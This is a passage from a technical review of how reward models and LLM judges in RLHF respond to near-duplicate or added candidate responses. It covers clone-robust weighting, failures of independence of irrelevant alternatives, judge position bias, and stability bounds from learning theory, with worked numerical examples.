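The choice of topics also made a reversal likely. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to this prompt may not split so sharply by topic, and that the study does not show how common near-duplicates are in practice. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 adds no larger test. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, whose authors include all three inventors of the method, restates the theorem without a new experiment. Nobody appears to have replicated the result or tried the method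 on human preference data.

### What the weights depend on

The guarantee holds only for a fixed embedding, distance and reference space. Halpern and colleagues write that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. This is difficult for text. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is unsafe for children" differ by two letters, and an embedding that places them close together would make K very large. The theorem would then protect only against much closer duplicates.

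The reference space affects the ranking even without duplicates. If C lay in an empty part of S and received more than 40% of the weight, B would rank first from the start. Weighting would keep this order stable, but the order would depend on the shape of S as well as on what annotators prefer.

In the main Paris analysis, S was a unit cube with 1,500 dimensions. If its coordinates run from 0 to 1, a random point in it typically lies about 22 units from the origin, whereas embeddings from this OpenAI model have length 1. Nearly all the points that determine the weights are therefore far from any real text. Procaccia and colleagues note that the cube may contain many points that are not reasonable answers. They repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed responses, and romance again scored highest on both datasets. However, the theorem assumes that S stays the same, and they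 computed the coordinates separately for each dataset, so the cube may have covered different parts of the embedding space before and after the addition.

Computing exact volumes in so many dimensions is impractical, so the team estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. Each dataset contained about 2,000 responses, or an average of 50 points per response. A response with a very small region may contain none of them, and its comparison then drops out of the loss.

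Most responses in such datasets also appear in only one comparison, as they did in the Paris study, whereas the theorem assumes that the win rate of every pair is known. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one candidate, which would give each candidate more comparisons. The weights could then correct for clusters that are still close to each other. They leave open which clustering method would work best. Large clusters would hide real differences in quality, while small ones would leave few comparisons per cluster. Adding one response could also change the clusters.

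Deduplication has a similar problem. Suppose developers pool the data of all responses within a fixed distance of each other. If a pool contains two slightly different responses, adding a copy of one shifts the pooled win rates towards that response's own. A small change in wording can also move a response into or out of a pool.

Replacing the voting rule would solve the problem for exact copies. Halpern and colleagues discuss *maximal lotteries*, which assign probabilities to responses so that no other assignment beats them in average majority margin. In the example, A beats both B and C by majority, so it gets all the probability however many copies of C there are. But in other cases an approximate clone can change the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original.

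### Giving near-duplicates equal weights

In the square, (1, 1) receives a weight of 0.025 and its near-duplicate receives 0.395. With unlimited data this is harmless, because only the sum of the two weights affects the other scores. With limited data, the comparisons that involve (1, 1) would have almost no effect on the fit, even though they are just as informative as those that involve its near-duplicate.

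Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise these unequal weights and point out that the weights jump when two near-duplicates become identical, since exact copies share their weight equally. They apply their own method to combining the tasks of a benchmark into one score, and do not train a reward model.

They propose several axioms for the weights. Every response should have positive weight, and responses in symmetric positions should have equal weights. Near-duplicates should have nearly equal weights, and moving a response slightly should change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-duplicate should barely change the weights of responses more than some distance α away.

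Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the other axioms conflict with another natural requirement, that a group of near-duplicates always keeps the total weight of the response it replaces. For example, with one isolated response and a tight cluster of three, symmetry gives the cluster about half the weight. If the cluster's members are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should share the weight of one response, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. The third then has twice the weight of each of the other two, however close together all three are.

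Their solution is to let every point within distance r of some response cast one vote, which it splits equally among all the responses within that distance. The weight of x is its share of all votes:

$$g_r(x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(B_r(S))}\int_{B_r(x)} \frac{dz}{\#\{y \in S : \lVert z-y\rVert < r\}}$$

In this formula, S is the set of candidates, B_r(x) is the ball of radius r around x, and B_r(S) is the union of these balls. With r = 0.4, the three original responses in the square each have weight 1/3. Adding (0.9, 1) gives the two near-duplicates a weight of 0.183 each and the other two responses 0.317 each.

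These weights satisfy all the axioms, with α = 2r, but near-duplicates can still change the learned reward. If the balls around x and another response z overlap, each response gets half of every vote in the overlap. Adding an exact copy of x reduces z's share to a third, which changes the mix of comparisons. The robustness theorem for weighted maximum likelihood therefore does not extend to candidates within 2r of each other.

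Choosing the radius r is also difficult in high dimensions. Two responses a tenth of the radius apart share 94% of their neighbourhoods in the plane, but only about 5% in 1,500 dimensions, so each would keep almost all its weight. To reduce the weight of paraphrases, the radius would have to be much larger than the distance between them, which makes overlaps with unrelated responses more likely. Estimating the weights also takes a lot of computation. For nine responses, the basic algorithm's accuracy guarantee requires about 2.3 million random points per response to get every weight within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

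### Weighting by what the current policy writes

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use weights for a different purpose in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model usually learns from responses by the starting policy π₁, but training then changes the policy, and the reward model becomes less accurate on the new responses. They therefore retrain the reward model on the same comparisons after each stage of policy training. If π is the current policy, a comparison between y and y′ gets the weight

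$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)\,\pi_1(y' \mid x)}$$

*Importance weighting* reweights the comparisons so that, on average, they behave as if the current policy had written the responses. How much a response counts then no longer depends on how often the original policy produced it.

The two methods weight responses according to different mixes. Weighted maximum likelihood approximates a fit in which every part of the reference space counts by its volume, even if a language model would never write the responses there. Importance weighting counts responses by how often the current policy writes them, so if that policy often paraphrases C, then C keeps a large weight by design. In the earlier example, suppose the starting policy writes a version of C half of the time and the current policy only a fifth of the time. B then ranks first under the starting policy's mix, and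 A ranks first under the current one. This change is desirable if the reward is meant to fit the current policy, but not if it is meant to be independent of the mix.

The experiments provide little evidence about near-duplicates, because they were designed to test policy training. On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages with the corrected reward, compared with 62.9% under standard training. A larger reward model judged the summaries in place of humans. In a comparison with a single random seed, about two thirds of the gain came from a separate change, penalising drift from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting policy.

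The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly equal. Importance weights can vary enormously, and Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. To limit the variation, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that is 22,000 times as likely under the current policy would count only about 1% more.

Importance weighting also requires the probability that the original policy would write each response. Developers who generate their own candidates can compute this, but it is often unavailable for public preference datasets that mix responses from many models. The method does not protect against near-duplicates that someone adds by hand, because a copy's ratio would usually be close to the original's, so both would count in full.

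## What if a judgement depends on which other candidates are shown?

The weighting methods change how much each comparison counts, but they assume that every pair of responses has one fixed win rate. Annotators might judge A against B differently when C is also shown. InstructGPT's labellers saw several responses at once, so any such effect would already be in their rankings. Deleting C from the dataset would not remove the effect, because the remaining comparisons would still have been made by people who had seen C.

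### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for choices from a list. Each option y has a positive strength v(y), and the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of the total strength:

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{v(y)}{\sum_{z \in S} v(z)}$$

The odds of choosing y over y′ are then v(y)/v(y′), whatever else S contains. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). If v(y) = exp(r(y)) and S has two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

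The standard counterexample to Luce's axiom involves two buses. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1, so each of the three options gets a third of the commuters. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* points out that, realistically, 50% would still drive. The two buses would split the other 50% evenly, which raises the odds of car against red bus to 2 to 1.

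IIA can also fail when people only ever choose between two options. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2* gives an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, in which people split evenly between trips to Rome and Paris. Everyone prefers Paris plus one dollar to Paris alone, but a dollar is too little to change anyone's choice between the cities, so people also split evenly between Rome and Paris plus a dollar. Luce's axiom rules this out, because if Paris plus a dollar is far stronger than Paris, and Paris is as strong as Rome, then Paris plus a dollar must be far stronger than Rome.

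IIA is a claim about how people choose, while stability is a property of the procedure that estimates something from their choices. A Bradley-Terry reward model satisfies IIA by construction, since its predicted odds between A and B depend only on their two scores. But those scores can change with the candidates in the training data. The fitting procedure in the earlier example is unstable because the predicted odds of A against B were 1.07 to 1 with one C in the data and 0.90 to 1 with two, even though both fitted models satisfy IIA.

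A method can also be stable without satisfying IIA. For example, it could record the share of choices each option received, separately for every list. With 10,000 choices per list, removing one recorded choice would change these shares by at most 0.0001, but the shares could still violate IIA by any amount.

### Pairs and longer lists

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers fit a model that assumes IIA to choices that violate it. In its main example, 60% of annotators like one kind of response and the other 40% like a second kind, and each annotator picks at random among the responses of the kind they like.

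Ordinary reward fitting works well for this population because one set of scores fits every pair. When annotators compare one response of each kind, they prefer the first kind 60% of the time, and a single score gap reproduces that rate exactly. Two responses of the same kind each win half the time, which a gap of 0 reproduces.

Now suppose that annotators pick the best of three responses, where y₁ and y₂ are of the first kind and y₃ is of the second. The 60% who like the first kind split their choices, so y₁ and y₂ get 30% each and y₃ gets 40%. If developers fit scores to these choices with Luce's formula, the best fit satisfies

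$$r(y_3) - r(y_1) = \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.288$$

The response that most people like less gets the higher score, and collecting more data would not correct it.

In general, the fit ranks the first kind higher only if annotators choose it more often than random picking would. Let q be the share of the first kind in the language model's output and K the length of the list. Among lists that contain both kinds, random picking selects the first kind with probability

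$$F = \frac{q - q^K}{1 - q^K - (1-q)^K}$$

For pairs, F is always 1/2, so any majority wins. With q = 0.8, F rises to 0.60 for three responses and 0.66 for four, and it approaches 0.80 as lists get longer. A 60% majority therefore loses once lists have four responses. A language model that already writes mostly what the majority likes makes the problem worse, because it raises q.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policy then ends up producing only the second kind as the dataset grows. This result depends on their training objective, in which the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters less as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, a gap of 0.288 would shift the odds between the two kinds by a fixed factor.

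They also tested the effect on a reward model built from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who preferred a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each of the 800 training queries contained one answer of each type, the reward model chose correctly on about 70% of test pairs. With one short answer and three informative ones per query, accuracy fell below 50%. As before, the short answer gets 30% of the choices, while each informative one gets only about 23%. With two answers of each type, each informative answer would get 35% and each short one 15%, so the failure depends on the unequal mix.

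Xu and colleagues mention splitting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices as a possible remedy. This would not help in the three-response example if the chosen response counts as beating the other two. Then y₁ would beat y₃ in 30% of the records and lose to it in 40%, which gives the same wrong gap of 0.288. Full rankings, which InstructGPT's labellers provided, would work because the 60% who like the first kind would place both y₁ and y₂ above y₃.

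Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem in this example only because annotators are indifferent between responses of the same kind. In Debreu's example, people are not indifferent between the two Paris trips. If they compare all three pairs of trips equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit predicts that 68% would choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome, but only 50% do. Pairwise fitting is less affected by failures of IIA than fitting to longer lists, but approximate clones can still cause reversals.

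Some other learning algorithms fail on pairs even when the Bradley-Terry fit is right. *Inclusive learning*, which aims to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. To match the 60% win rate, the model has to make each response of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each response of the second. If there are 10 possible responses of each kind, the first kind makes up 60% of the output, as intended. If there are still 10 of the first kind but 100 of the second, the first kind's share drops to 15/115, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more equivalent phrasings than one that takes ten.

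### What choices among three responses reveal

A model without IIA has to allow that people who like one response may also tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the *correlated probit model*, in which a random person's values for n responses follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. The person chooses the response they value most.

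They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot determine Σ, however many are collected. Suppose three responses all have a mean value of 0. Every pair then splits evenly whatever the correlations, so the correlations can't be inferred from pairwise data. But they do affect how often each response is the best of three. If the three values are independent and equally spread out, each response is best a third of the time. If the first two are almost perfectly correlated, like the two buses, each of them is best about 25% of the time and the third about 50%.

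Their main theorem is that best-of-three choices determine both μ and Σ for any number of responses, once one fixes the zero point and the scale. The proof first recovers the probability of every ordering of three responses:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three})$$

These probabilities determine the means and correlations within each group of three, up to a scale. The difference between two responses must vary by the same amount in every group that contains both, which puts all the groups on a common scale.

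The number of choices needed to estimate every entry to within ε grows roughly as n²/ε², and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that no method can improve much on this rate. But their guarantee also contains a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower bound on the probability of any ordering of any three responses. Three responses have six orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, though the method may need far less data in practice. The guarantee is weakest when some responses are near-duplicates, because hardly anyone ranks an unrelated response between two paraphrases, which makes γ close to zero.

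The gains on real data were small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used people's rankings or ratings of sushi, jokes and films to predict which of two further items a person would prefer. The correlated model trained on best-of-three choices was at most two percentage points more accurate than an ordinary model with IIA, and usually no better. When trained on pairs instead, the correlated model did worse than the ordinary model on nearly every dataset. On simulated data it also learned correlations that did not exist, and its results could depend on the starting parameters. More pairs would not remove this instability, because many values of Σ fit the pairs equally well.

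*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a similar limit for a model that gives each response both a mean reward and a spread. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every pairwise probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot identify the means and spreads. Adding the probability that each response clears two fixed quality levels makes them identifiable.

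### When developers assume the wrong list

To use any of these models, we must specify which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when we specify them incorrectly. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

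Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds. A robot saw one route that a simulated person had chosen, and inferred from it how much the person minded lava and long routes. In the typical run, assuming the wrong set of routes did not reduce the reward the robot then earned. The robot lost the most reward when the person could not choose the best route and the robot also did not know about some of the routes the person could choose. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the best route was unavailable but the robot knew about all the routes the person could choose, the average loss was 0.23.

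The large losses occurred because the person's choice could be the worst route on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. Errors can also cancel out, making the expected loss zero, if the person would choose the same route from either set and each set is equally likely to be the true one or the assumed one.

Developers who collect comparisons know which responses they displayed, but not which ones the annotators read. If annotators skip the last response in a long list, they never choose it, and a model fitted to the full list treats it as if everyone had rejected it. The error comes from assuming that annotators considered more responses than they did, although Freedman and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be safer than the alternatives.

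### Judges that read several responses together

Many developers ask a language model to compare two responses or rank a list, rather than using a reward model that scores each response alone. The model's preference between two responses can then depend on a third.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a third response alters how a judge ranks the other two. They used two Llama 3 models as judges and took responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each judge ranked responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions in both lists. The researchers counted how often the judges reversed their ranking of A and B.

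A larger experiment used options for classifying text instead of responses. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They started with the correct label for a text and its strongest incorrect rival, added one more option, and checked whether the top choice changed. They chose their hypotheses and analysis in advance and measured how much results varied between identical calls.

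In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of the responses. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of responses in both orders.

| Judge | What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Tripathi and colleagues) | Third response, listed last | 10.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Third response, listed first | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B (Tripathi and colleagues) | Third response, listed last | 7.1% |
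| Llama 3 70B | Third response, listed first | 13.5% |
| Jev (Rajput and colleagues), banking queries | Nothing, identical call | 1% |
| Jev | One added option, not a paraphrase | 5–6% |
| Jev | Added paraphrase of the wrong answer | 15% |
| Four model families (Awuni and colleagues) | Order of the two responses | 55.4% |

A judge that flipped a coin every time would reverse its verdict in 50% of order swaps, so a rate of 55.4% means that many verdicts depend on position. Any test of added candidates has to control for order, as Tripathi and colleagues and Rajput and colleagues both did. The Llama rates have no baseline from repeated identical lists, so random variation may account for some of them. Jev's rates are well above its baseline, but some of the 15% may be harmless switches from the wrong answer to a paraphrase of it. Accuracy barely changed when Rajput and colleagues added one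 option.

The paraphrase test also tests the two-buses problem. On items where both original answers were plausible, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the correct answer's average probability from 0.656 to 0.640. Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49. A second model, which scores each option separately and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, came close to that prediction. Reading the options together therefore kept the correct answer from losing much probability to a paraphrase of the wrong one.

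Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option made the relative scores almost independent of the list, but Jev picked the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Separate scores can also be too coarse to choose between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. A judge that compared two responses directly almost always chose one, and its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large.

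Direct comparison can also exaggerate superficial differences. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the responses were compared directly, but in only 9% when they were scored separately. The experiment changed a response in the pair, so it is not evidence about adding or removing candidates.

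Even when a judge only compares pairs, the result can depend on the candidate set. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 models preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% to 10.8% of cases. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then B wins when A is removed and C wins when B is removed. To avoid comparing every pair, developers often compare all responses with one fixed opponent, or *anchor*. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that the choice of anchor alone can change the correlation with human judgements by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

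### Rewards measured against the group

As the earlier GRPO example showed, the training signal for a response can depend on its group even when every score is fixed. A new candidate can also reverse the direction of training, because a response becomes more likely if its *advantage*, its reward minus the group's mean, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes three responses with rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

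| Reward | Advantage in the group of three | With a second response at 0.1 | With a second response at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The middle response has zero advantage in the original group. Adding a second poor response lowers the group's mean from 0.5 to 0.4, so training now makes the middle response more likely. Adding a second good response instead raises the mean, so training makes the middle response less likely.

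If the group is a random sample from the current policy, these effects average out. In a group of n, the advantage equals (1 − 1/n) times the difference between a response's reward and the mean of the other rewards. The policy generates the other responses independently, so subtracting their mean adds noise to the update but does not change its average direction. This argument fails if developers remove near-duplicates from the group or add responses by hand. It also no longer holds exactly if they divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that depends on the response's own reward.

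### When a new candidate should change a judgement

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B because A gives a convincing calculation of a drug dose. The annotator then reads a third response and learns from it that A's calculation confuses milligrams with micrograms. The annotator now prefers B, and this reversal is legitimate because the third response revealed an error in A.

That fact remains true when the third response is removed, so developers could show annotators only A and B again, with a note about the error. If the reversal persists, the third response provided information, whereas if it disappears, the reversal depended on having the third response in the list.

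Many of the measured shifts could not have come from new information in the added candidates. Adding an unrelated news topic, which reveals nothing about what a bank customer is asking, typically changed Jev's log-odds between the two original answers by about 0.2, more than the variation between identical calls. A paraphrase of an existing response also gives a judge almost no new information.

A legitimate reversal also affects data that developers have already collected. If A contains an error that nobody had noticed, its earlier wins against other responses are unreliable too. Adding the third response and its comparisons to the dataset would not correct those wins, so developers would need to ask annotators to judge the earlier comparisons again.

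## What does learning theory guarantee when a comparison or a response is removed?

Deleting one comparison, without asking annotators to judge the others again, leaves the rest of the reward model's training data unchanged. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the fit penalises large weights, there is a proven limit on how much this deletion can change the gap between any two responses' scores. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The known limits are much weaker for the large neural networks that developers use.

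### Worst-case and average-case stability

Write A_S for the model that an algorithm learns from the training set S, and ℓ(A_S, z) for its loss on a test comparison z. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

$$\big|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S \setminus i}, z)\big| \le \beta$$

for every training set S, every removed comparison i and every test comparison z. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define three weaker properties, which average over some of these choices.

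| Property | What changes by at most β |
|---|---|
| Uniform stability | The loss on any test comparison, for any training set |
| Hypothesis stability | The loss on a random test comparison, averaged over random training sets |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | The loss on the removed comparison itself, averaged over random training sets |
| Error stability | The expected test loss, for any training set |

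Uniform stability implies the other three. Error stability permits large changes in loss that cancel out on average. For example, if removing a comparison raises the loss by 1 on half of all test comparisons and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the expected loss stays the same even though the learned reward is very different.

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted stability mainly as a way to bound the gap between training loss and test loss. A model usually has a lower loss on a training comparison than on a fresh one, because it has already adapted to the training comparison. Suppose we replace training comparison i with a fresh comparison z′ and retrain. Now z′ is a training comparison. Since both comparisons are independent draws from the same distribution, the retrained model's average loss on z′ equals the original model's average training loss. Writing Sⁱ for the training set after the replacement,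 the expected gap is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A_S, z') - \ell(A_{S^i}, z')\big] \le 2\beta$$

The factor of 2 is the same one as before, and comes from replacing a comparison instead of deleting it. If one training comparison can hardly change the loss on any comparison, the model cannot have gained much by fitting its own training data.

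Developers often report a reward model's accuracy instead, the share of test pairs that it orders correctly. Each pair is scored right or wrong, so uniform stability for accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and it is 1 if any deletion can flip even one nearly tied pair. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this with a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the correct answer's lead grows from 0 to a chosen margin γ. If no deletion changes a lead by more than 0.02, none changes this loss by more than 0.02/γ.

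### The bound for a linear Bradley-Terry reward

Let the reward be r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features with length at most R and θ is the list of weights to learn. For comparison i, let zᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, a vector of length at most 2R. The fit minimises

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

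Let θ̂ be the minimiser, and let θ′ be the minimiser after removing comparison i from the sum but still dividing by n. The proof has four steps.

1. The gradient of comparison i's loss is −pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the outcome the annotator did not choose. Its length is at most 2R.
2. At θ′, all the remaining terms of F balance out. The gradient of F there is just the removed term's gradient divided by n, so its length is at most 2R/n.
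3. At θ̂, the gradient of F is zero. The penalty makes F curve upwards in every direction, so its gradient at distance d from θ̂ has length at least 2λd. The distance between θ̂ and θ′ is therefore at most R/(λn).
4. The features of two responses differ by at most 2R, so the gap between their scores changes by at most

$$2R \cdot \frac{R}{\lambda n} = \frac{2R^2}{\lambda n}$$

This result agrees with Bousquet and Elisseeff's general theorem, which covers any convex loss with bounded slope. The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1, so 2R²/(λn) also bounds the change in loss and can be used as β.

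With R = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, removing one comparison changes any score gap by at most 0.02. A predicted win rate then changes by at most half a percentage point.

The constant in the bound depends on conventions. The bound doubles to 0.04 if developers divide by n − 1 after the removal, because each remaining comparison gains a little weight. It also doubles if λ/2 multiplies the squared weights instead of λ. The length of the features matters more, because the bound grows with R². If a frozen language model supplies features of length 10 instead of 1, the bound for the same fit is 2.

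Removing one comparison can change a score gap by about half the limit of 0.02. For example, if a comparison's feature difference has length 2 and is at right angles to all the others, only that comparison affects the score gap along it, and removing it changes this gap by about 0.01. Most comparisons matter less because, by step 1, the limit is proportional to pᵢ, evaluated for the model trained without comparison i. If that model already gives the annotator's choice a probability of 95%, the limit falls from 0.02 to 0.001.

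Without a penalty, the bound is infinite. The earlier example of a single comparison that links two groups of responses shows why. A larger λ gives a tighter bound but moves all scores closer together, which may reduce accuracy.

The guarantee on test loss is also less useful than the small value of β suggests. With β = 0.02, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 0.04. But this is an average over possible datasets, and developers have only one. For a single dataset, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that with probability 1 − δ,

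$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where M is the largest possible loss, about 16.7 here. With δ = 5%, the added terms come to about 10, whereas a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of only 0.69. Raising λ to 1 would reduce the added terms to 0.12, but the model could then never predict a win rate above 84%.

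### Removing a response, a prompt or an annotator

Removing several comparisons is the same as removing them one at a time, so the limits for each removal add up. The table still uses R = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, with equal weight on every comparison.

| What someone removes | Comparisons lost | Largest change in any score gap |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 0.02 |
| One of four ranked responses | 3 | 0.06 |
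| One of nine ranked responses | 8 | 0.16 |
| A prompt with nine ranked responses | 36 | 0.72 |
| One of 40 annotators with equal workloads | 250 | 5 |

A change of 0.16 could raise a predicted win rate from 50% to 54%, while a change of 5 could raise it to 99%, so the last row guarantees almost nothing.

These figures assume that the other comparisons keep their weight. InstructGPT's training instead gave every prompt the same total weight, so removing a response makes the prompt's remaining comparisons count more. If all prompts have nine responses, the limit for removing one response doubles to 0.32.

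The same limits apply to adding a response, even a near-duplicate, because adding a response is the reverse of removing it. Adding one to a ranking of eight creates eight comparisons. If the enlarged dataset has 10,000 comparisons, this changes any score gap by at most 0.16.

### Comparisons that are not independent

The limits on score changes hold for any dataset, even if its comparisons depend on each other. The bounds on test loss require independent comparisons, because their proofs replace a training comparison with a fresh one.

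Comparisons from one ranking are not independent. If the 36 comparisons among nine responses were independent, they could come out in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 362,880 ways to rank them. If an annotator misreads one response, all eight comparisons involving it may be wrong. Comparisons by the same annotator are also related across prompts, because someone who always prefers longer answers will make the same kind of choice hundreds of times.

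One solution is to treat something larger than a comparison as the independent unit. In *Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability*, Agarwal and Niyogi (2009) study algorithms that rank items by a learned score. The items are drawn independently, and the loss is averaged over pairs of items. Agarwal and Niyogi prove that ranking algorithms with a squared-norm penalty like the one above are stable, and use this stability to bound test loss.

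The limit depends heavily on whether the unit removed is an item or a pair. Each of m items appears in a fraction 2/m of all pairs, so removing one item from a linear Bradley-Terry fit on all pairs changes any score gap by at most 4R²/(λm), which is 0.04 for 10,000 items. Those items form about 50 million pairs, and counting each pair as a separate example gives a limit of 0.000004. That limit is correct for removing one pair, but treating the pairs as independent would greatly overstate how much evidence the dataset contains.

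Reward data differ from this setting because annotators compare responses only within a prompt. Search engines likewise rank documents separately for each query. Lan and colleagues (2008), in *Query-Level Stability and Generalization in Learning to Rank*, define stability by the effect of changing a whole query. They apply this definition to Ranking SVM, which sums the loss over all pairs of documents, and to IRSVM, which adjusts for the number of pairs per query.

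Reward models need the same adjustment. If every comparison counts equally, removing a prompt with nine responses can have six times the effect of removing one with four, because it removes 36 comparisons instead of 6. If every prompt counts equally, as in InstructGPT's weighting, the limit on the effect of removing one is 2R²/(λm) for m prompts, however many responses each has.

Prompts are still not independent if the same annotators judge many of them. Treating each annotator as one unit would solve this, but 40 annotators would provide only 40 independent units, too few for a useful bound.

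### The pattern of comparisons

The worst-case bound depends on the number of comparisons but not on which pairs annotators compare, although the choice of pairs can greatly affect the error in practice. Suppose nine responses are equally good, and annotators make 360 comparisons. If they compare all 36 pairs ten times each, the estimated gap between any two responses has a standard error of 0.30 in a fit without a penalty. If they instead arrange the responses in a line and compare only neighbours, 45 times each, the estimated gap between neighbours still has a standard error of 0.30. But errors accumulate along the line, so the standard error of the gap between the two ends is 0.84.

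Removing the middle response takes away 90 comparisons in the line and 80 in the full design. It splits the line into two groups with no comparisons between them, while the eight remaining responses in the full design are all still compared directly with each other.

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to reward models that can also generalise between similar responses. They represent the dataset as a network with responses as nodes. Some links are comparisons, and others connect responses that the pretrained model already treats as related. The uncertainty about the gap between two responses' scores then depends on the paths between them.

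One theoretical analysis compares two ways of generating candidate responses. In the usual method, a language model writes each response independently. In the tree method, it branches from shared beginnings, so many responses have the same opening text. The analysis predicts that the tree method does better when responses are very diverse and links between similar responses remain uncertain. When those links are nearly certain, it predicts that independent responses do better on diverse tasks. In the other cases studied, neither method has an advantage that grows with the data.

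The predicted differences are small at realistic sizes. In the case that favours trees, the advantage grows as (log n)^(1−α)/log log n, where α, between 0 and 1, describes the structure of the task. With α = 0.5 and n = 20,000 comparisons, this factor is about 1.4, ignoring unknown constants.

Qiu and colleagues also trained reward models on about 20,000 comparisons of each kind for three tasks, then used them to train policies. GPT-4 labelled the preferences and judged the results. Policies trained with the tree data won 74% of match-ups on dialogue, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on summarising conversations, averaging 65%. The pattern of comparisons may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 saw the shared beginning as context when it labelled the tree data. The experiment measured the policies' quality but not their stability, since nobody removed a response and retrained.

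### Stochastic gradient descent

The bounds so far assume that training finds the exact minimum. Reward models instead learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly draws a few training examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on those examples. In *Train faster, generalize better* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer showed that this procedure can be stable even without a penalty.

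Their proof runs the procedure on two datasets that differ in one comparison, with the same random draws in both runs. Most steps then use the same comparison in both. If the loss is convex and the step size is not too large, such a step cannot move the two sets of weights further apart. Only a step that draws the differing comparison can do so. For the linear reward above, this adds at most 4Rα to the distance, where α is the step size. Over T steps this happens T/n times on average, so the expected change in any score gap is at most

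$$\frac{8R^2 \alpha T}{n}$$

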